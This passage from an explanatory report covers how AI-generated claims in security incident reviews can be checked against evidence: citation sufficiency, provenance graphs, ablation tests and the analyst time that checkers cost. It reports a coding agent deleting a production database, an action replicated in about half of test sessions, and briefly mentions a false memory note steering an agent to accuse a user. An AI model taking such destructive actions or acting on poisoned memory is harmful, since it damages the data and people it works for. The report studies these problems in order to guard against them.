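- The citation is present if it points to a record that exists.
- It is relevant if the record concerns the claim. The gateway's 08:40 entry is barely relevant, and the sign-in at 09:02 is more so.
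- It is sufficient if the record is enough to assert the claim. The sign-in is not, because Ortiz could have made it herself while traveling.
- The model actually used it if the record affected what the model wrote.

Smoothed claims, for example, have relevant sources but not sufficient ones.

Use is the hardest property to establish. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of 71 works on tracing AI agents, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that a model may cite a passage it did not use or act on one it never mentions. The usual test is to remove the cited record and run the model again. If the model still makes the claim about the stolen password without the sign-in record, it probably based the claim on something else, such as its general knowledge of attacks. But it may also have had a second good source, so an unchanged claim does not prove the citation false.

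The same test works on checkers. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) removes evidence to see whether a checker's verdict depends on it. A checker that still marks "L14 sent 2.1 GB" as supported after the firewall record is removed should not be used in incident review.

An analyst about to act cares most about whether the evidence is sufficient to support a claim, because a well-supported claim is safe to rely on even if the model reached it by luck. Whether the model used that evidence matters more to the engineers who maintain the system, because a model that reaches right answers without using its evidence will eventually reach a wrong one the same way.

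### Provenance graphs

Provenance is the recorded path from a claim back to the tool output and processing steps behind it. Engineers often store it as a graph. In the scheme Wang and colleagues propose in their survey, some nodes are content, such as a log entry or a sentence in the report, others are actions, such as a query, and typed connections link them. For the Ortiz narrative, a graph could record that the identity agent ran a query, that the query returned the 09:02 sign-in, that a summary was based on this record, and that the final sentence was based on the summary. An analyst could follow the path back in seconds and find the step where a detail disappeared.

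An analyst can trust some of these connections more than others. Software can log directly that a query returned a record, but a person or a model has to judge whether the record supports a sentence. A citation that the model wrote itself is only an unverified claim of support, and the survey ranks this kind of connection as the weakest.

Influence is also different from support. A false note in an agent's memory can cause the agent to accuse Ortiz without giving any reason to believe the accusation. The graph should record the note's influence because it explains the mistake, but a checker must not count the note as evidence.

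The survey's scheme deliberately has no connection for "happened after". Each node already has a timestamp, and the order of two events does not show that the later one depended on the earlier one. To establish dependence, someone has to rerun the process without the suspected cause, unless the software started one step in direct response to the other. Order does not establish dependence between events in the incident either. A complete graph of the AI system's work could trace the sentence "an attacker signed in and ran PowerShell" to two genuine records and still contain no evidence for the link between them.

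Investigators can occasionally test a causal link by experiment. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) did this for public reports of harm caused by AI agents in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*. In one incident, a coding agent deleted a company's production database, and the report blamed tests that shared a database with the live site. The researchers built two copies of the setup that differed only in whether the tests shared the live site's database. Current models deleted the data in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 sessions without it. This is good evidence that sharing the database can lead to the deletion, but not proof that it did in the original incident.

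Before building any copies, the researchers compared 253 incident records with more detailed sources. They corrected 76 of them, usually changing a number, a date or a model's name, and found 2 that conflicted outright with their sources. One headline blamed an AI agent for deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and attributed the deletion to human error.

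A SOC can run the encoded PowerShell command on an isolated machine to find out whether the command uploads anything, even though it can rarely reproduce the intrusion itself.

### Writing from records or checking afterward

A system can avoid some of this work if it writes only from records it has already selected. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, trained a model to produce each sentence with the tool result behind it and a label marking the sentence as quotation, compression or inference. The label would help an analyst because an inference needs more scrutiny than a quotation. During training, an answer with even one invalid source earned no reward.

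On questions about images, the model's sources passed an automatic check about 94 percent of the time. It answered 78 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 71 percent for a similar model trained to use tools without recording sources, and it made 30 percent fewer tool calls. The remaining errors show that a well-sourced answer can still be wrong. The answers averaged only two or three sentences, so an incident report would be a harder test.

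DeepFaith's results allow a rough comparison of the two approaches. Without the final check, its faithfulness was 0.86, so the structured evidence and writing instructions account for about three quarters of the rise from 0.68 to 0.92, and the check accounts for the rest. A round of repair after a failed check may matter less with better models. In *VERITYGATE* (2026), repair greatly increased the share of sound claims from the smallest model but helped Claude Sonnet only slightly.

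An account written from selected records can still mislead if the selection omits important evidence. If the system had selected the gateway, sign-in and PowerShell records but left out the firewall and the inventory, it could have written a fully sourced account that pointed toward an attack. Checking that account later against the same selection would not reveal the problem. The two methods therefore work best together, with the later check using all the records the investigation retrieved. Kamelhar also advises using different models to write and to judge, since a model that checks its own work is likely to miss the same errors again.

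### The analyst's time

Automatic checks take little time to run, and reviewing what they flag takes longer. *ProvenanceTrace* (Saxena, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) applied claim checking to a team of AI agents that gives investment advice. Across 840 runs, the software extracted about 27 claims per answer and linked 87 percent of them to support in the agents' logs. A run took 85 seconds on average, mostly for the agents' own work. If an analyst spent two minutes on each claim, reviewing all 27 would take 54 minutes, while reviewing only the three or four without linked support would take about 7. For comparison, the analysts at Google spent about four minutes editing a whole draft.

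Those savings depend on the checker. Saxena and colleagues used a language model as the judge and did not compare its verdicts with people's, so nobody knows how many of the 87 percent were faulty claims. False alarms also take time. Suppose 10 claims out of 100 are unsupported, and a checker with the 71 percent balanced accuracy mentioned above is as good at passing sound claims as it is at catching faulty ones. It will flag about 33 claims, of which only 7 are faulty, and miss the other 3 faulty claims. An analyst who finds that four out of five flagged claims are sound may soon stop reading the flags.

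A SOC can save more time by checking only what the next action depends on. For example, before isolating "her laptop", an analyst only needs to look up which machine ran the command and who owns it.
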